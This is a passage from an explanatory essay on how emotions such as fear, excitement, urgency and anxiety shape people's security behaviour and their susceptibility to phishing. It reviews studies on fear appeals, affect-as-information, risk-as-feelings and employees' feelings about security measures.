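Far more people intended to act than acted. Fear had little to do with this gap, unlike with the students who volunteered to tell a joke and then backed out. Some people couldn't remember the password or discovered that they had no account on the site. About three quarters of those with an account considered it unimportant, and most logged in once a year or less, so leaving it alone was sensible.

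Earlier trials had conflicting results about which kind of content makes a message effective. René van Bavel and his colleagues, whose experiment Zou and colleagues modelled theirs on, found that instructions alone were as effective as instructions and threats together, while threats alone were not. Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues (2020) say in *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security* that the research on what makes these messages effective is contradictory.

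The largest investigation of this question is *Examining the differential effectiveness of fear appeals in information security management* (2023), a meta-analysis of 383 studies. It found that efficacy, meaning people's belief that they can do something useful, was a better predictor of their motivation to protect themselves than perceived threat was. This supports telling people what to do. But it also found that fear played a central role and was more important than perceived threat.

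Risk-as-feelings predicts that last finding, because it separates being afraid from believing there is a danger. But the finding is correlational, so the direction of cause and effect in the models comes largely from theory. People who already intend to protect themselves may report more fear because they have been thinking about the danger.

Not every study finds that fear affects security behaviour. *Motivating the insider to protect organizational information assets*, a survey of 380 American employees, found no significant effect of fear, the severity of the threat or employees' vulnerability to it. The effectiveness of precautions and the burden of taking them did matter. Fear likely had little effect partly because the data at risk belonged to the employer. People can understand that a stolen customer database would be a disaster for the company without feeling afraid themselves. Allen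 Johnston and his colleagues found that fear appeals influenced employees' intentions more when the message made the threat personally relevant.

The 2023 meta-analysis also supports models in which fear can lead to two different responses, an idea Kim Witte set out in 1992 as the extended parallel process model. In this model, frightened people try to control the danger if they think they can deal with it, for instance by changing a password. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by deciding that hackers would never bother with them. This would explain why the most frightening film at the state fair discouraged visitors from having an X-ray. The model is also hard to reconcile with any simple version of risk-as-feelings, because the same fear can make people take a precaution or avoid thinking about the danger.

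### Emails that excite, worry or hurry people

Fraudsters usually can't put their targets in a bad mood beforehand, so the message has to produce the feeling. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, describes an experiment in which Tian, Jensen, Bott and Luo (2024) sent 474 students mock phishing emails designed to produce feelings that differed in valence, arousal and certainty. The researchers had first checked in a pilot with 241 others that the emails had the intended emotional effects.

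Students clicked more on pleasant messages than on unpleasant ones, and more on those that left them uncertain. Arousal had no significant effect.

Affect-as-information predicts the result for valence if people take a pleasant feeling as a sign that an email is safe. But the feeling came from the emails' content, and some of them promised financial rewards, according to *Don't Take the Bait*, an account of the study from the University of Alabama's Culverhouse College of Business. Someone who believes she may be owed money has a reason to click whether or not she is excited about it.

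The result for certainty is more surprising. Culverhouse College of Business lists hope, anxiety and curiosity as uncertain emotions, and anger and happiness as certain ones. In Lerner and Keltner's framework, uncertainty makes the world seem riskier, so uncertain readers should have clicked less. A simpler explanation is that people click to find out what an email is about. That would fit Baumeister's view that people often act to change how they feel, since opening the link could end the suspense.

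There was no clear sign of the extra clicks on emotionally arousing emails that risk-as-feelings might seem to predict. But a mock email about money is a poor test of whether strong emotion overrides judgement, because few emails arouse anything like the fear a nervous flyer feels at the airport.

Urgency has a clearer effect in at least one dataset. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) found that people were susceptible to 69.5% of phishing emails with urgent wording and 52.9% of those without, the strongest effect of any feature examined. Urgency may work partly through feelings, since people rely on their feelings more when they are short of time. A deadline also suggests that people will lose something by waiting. In the same study, emails that mentioned risks may have made people more vigilant. If so, a worrying message can make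 readers suspicious of the email, because they treat their unease as evidence about it.

The usual test of affect-as-information, which is to point out the source of a feeling and see whether the feeling still influences judgement, is harder to interpret for phishing. Schwarz and Clore could mention the weather because rain has no bearing on whether a person's life is going well. If employees click less after a trainer tells them that fraudsters write messages to excite them, they may have stopped treating excitement as a sign of safety. But they have also learned that an exciting email is more likely to be a fraud, which would be a good reason for caution even if they had never relied on the feeling.

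*Falling for Phishing* (2021), a study of how people respond to emails, found that emotions played a part in the responses of 95% of its participants. One said that excitement about a job offer would stop them from second-guessing it. The study also concludes that emotions can drive people to click on links even after they have identified an email as phishing, which is close to what risk-as-feelings describes.

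One of its examples shows how hard it is to establish that feeling has overridden judgement. A student noticed suspicious signs in a request that seemed to come from a supervisor but would have answered anyway, because the supervisor was in charge of the student's degree. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance that the email is fake. Answering a fake loses 10 points, and ignoring a real request loses 100. Answering then has an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and ignoring it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. By these numbers, the student is making the better choice despite being anxious. Clearer evidence would be someone who says she ought to delete the email and then replies to it.

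An article by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, applies the affect heuristic to fraud and everyday habits. People who want the money or romance a fraudster offers underestimate the risk and overlook warning signs. The article compares this with online piracy, where threats of lawsuits did little to stop people who were thinking about the music they would get, but cheap and convenient legal services reduced illegal copying. It suggests that people who reuse a weak password are also thinking about convenience, and that an easier way of logging in may help them as much as a warning. This is plausible, although someone who weighs the risk and still prefers the convenience needn't be relying on a feeling.

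### What employees feel about security

Research on emotion in security has concentrated on fear, but employees report many other feelings about security. For the doctoral thesis *More Than a Feeling*, von Preuschen von und zu Liebenstein (2025) surveyed 112 people and interviewed 26 employees about their organisations' security measures. The participants' emotions were varied and sometimes conflicting. They arose from people's own circumstances, their colleagues and the organisation, and they affected how people behaved, thought and dealt with each other.

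These are integral feelings, but they are often about security measures rather than hackers. An employee who is irritated by emails from the security team may take her irritation as evidence that the team's advice is pointless, which would be an example of affect-as-information. Or she may think the advice is sound but delete the email anyway because she can't face another training video.

Other research suggests that people's unprompted feelings about security are mostly unpleasant. *People want reassurance when making privacy-related decisions* collected "cyber stories", in which people described their own experiences without being asked about emotion, and found that the stories were generally negative. Participants also wanted reassurance and objected to attempts to turn them into technical experts by explaining encryption.

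Unpleasant feelings don't reliably make people careful. von Preuschen von und zu Liebenstein describes work by Burns and colleagues in which anxiety led employees to distance themselves from security and take fewer precautions, while interest led them to take more. Happiness was also associated with distancing and worse security behaviour. A theory based on valence can't easily explain why anxiety and happiness would have the same effect. Witte's model could explain the anxious employees' behaviour, since they may be controlling their fear by not thinking about its cause. The happy employees may see nothing to worry about, which is how Schwarz thought good moods work.

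The thesis also cites a study by de Kok and colleagues in which employees' feelings about security predicted their behaviour better than their thoughts about it did. Of the findings about employees, this one best supports risk-as-feelings, because it compares how well feelings and beliefs predict behaviour. But, as with the worried households by the river, feelings may predict behaviour better only because the questions measured beliefs less accurately than feelings.

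CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2021-2025* (2026) presents survey results suggesting that more people are giving up on security. The share who said that security information overwhelmed them to the point of inaction rose from 34% to 43% in three years. The share who felt that their data was "already out there" rose from 22% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and the share who always check messages for signs of phishing fell from 51% to 36%. CybSafe sells products meant to change security behaviour, so it has an interest in such findings. The results are consistent with people managing their fear by disengaging, but people whose data has leaked repeatedly may also have calmly concluded that protecting it is no longer worth the effort.

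Researchers have started to give emotion more attention. *How do you Feel about Cybersecurity?* (2023) found only 23 papers to review and noted that models of security behaviour had traditionally neglected emotion. In *MORPHEUS*, Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2025) place affect, thought and behaviour at the centre of a framework of 50 human factors in security. In their framework, personality, demographics and social setting influence people through these three. They mapped 302 reported links between factors and found that 82.8% ran in the directions the framework allows.

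The number of reported links suggests that the framework is a reasonable summary of what researchers have found, but it doesn't measure how strong any link is. Desolda and colleagues discuss an earlier review that identified 32 factors that predict who falls for phishing, none of them strongly. *Psychological Effects of Phishing Email Exposure* (Rafrastar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) also describes the research as fragmented, especially on how emotion relates to the long-term results of training.

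Papatsaroucha, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Human Vulnerability Assessment in Cybersecurity*, reviewed methods for assessing how vulnerable people are to attack, and criticised the field for treating vulnerability as fixed when it changes with circumstances. Yet their own classification groups emotions with personality traits as relatively stable characteristics, and lists time pressure and alertness separately as temporary states. The affect-as-information and risk-as-feelings hypotheses are mainly about what a person feels while deciding. An employee who scores as calm on a questionnaire may still open a malicious attachment months later, while she is anxiously waiting for medical test results.
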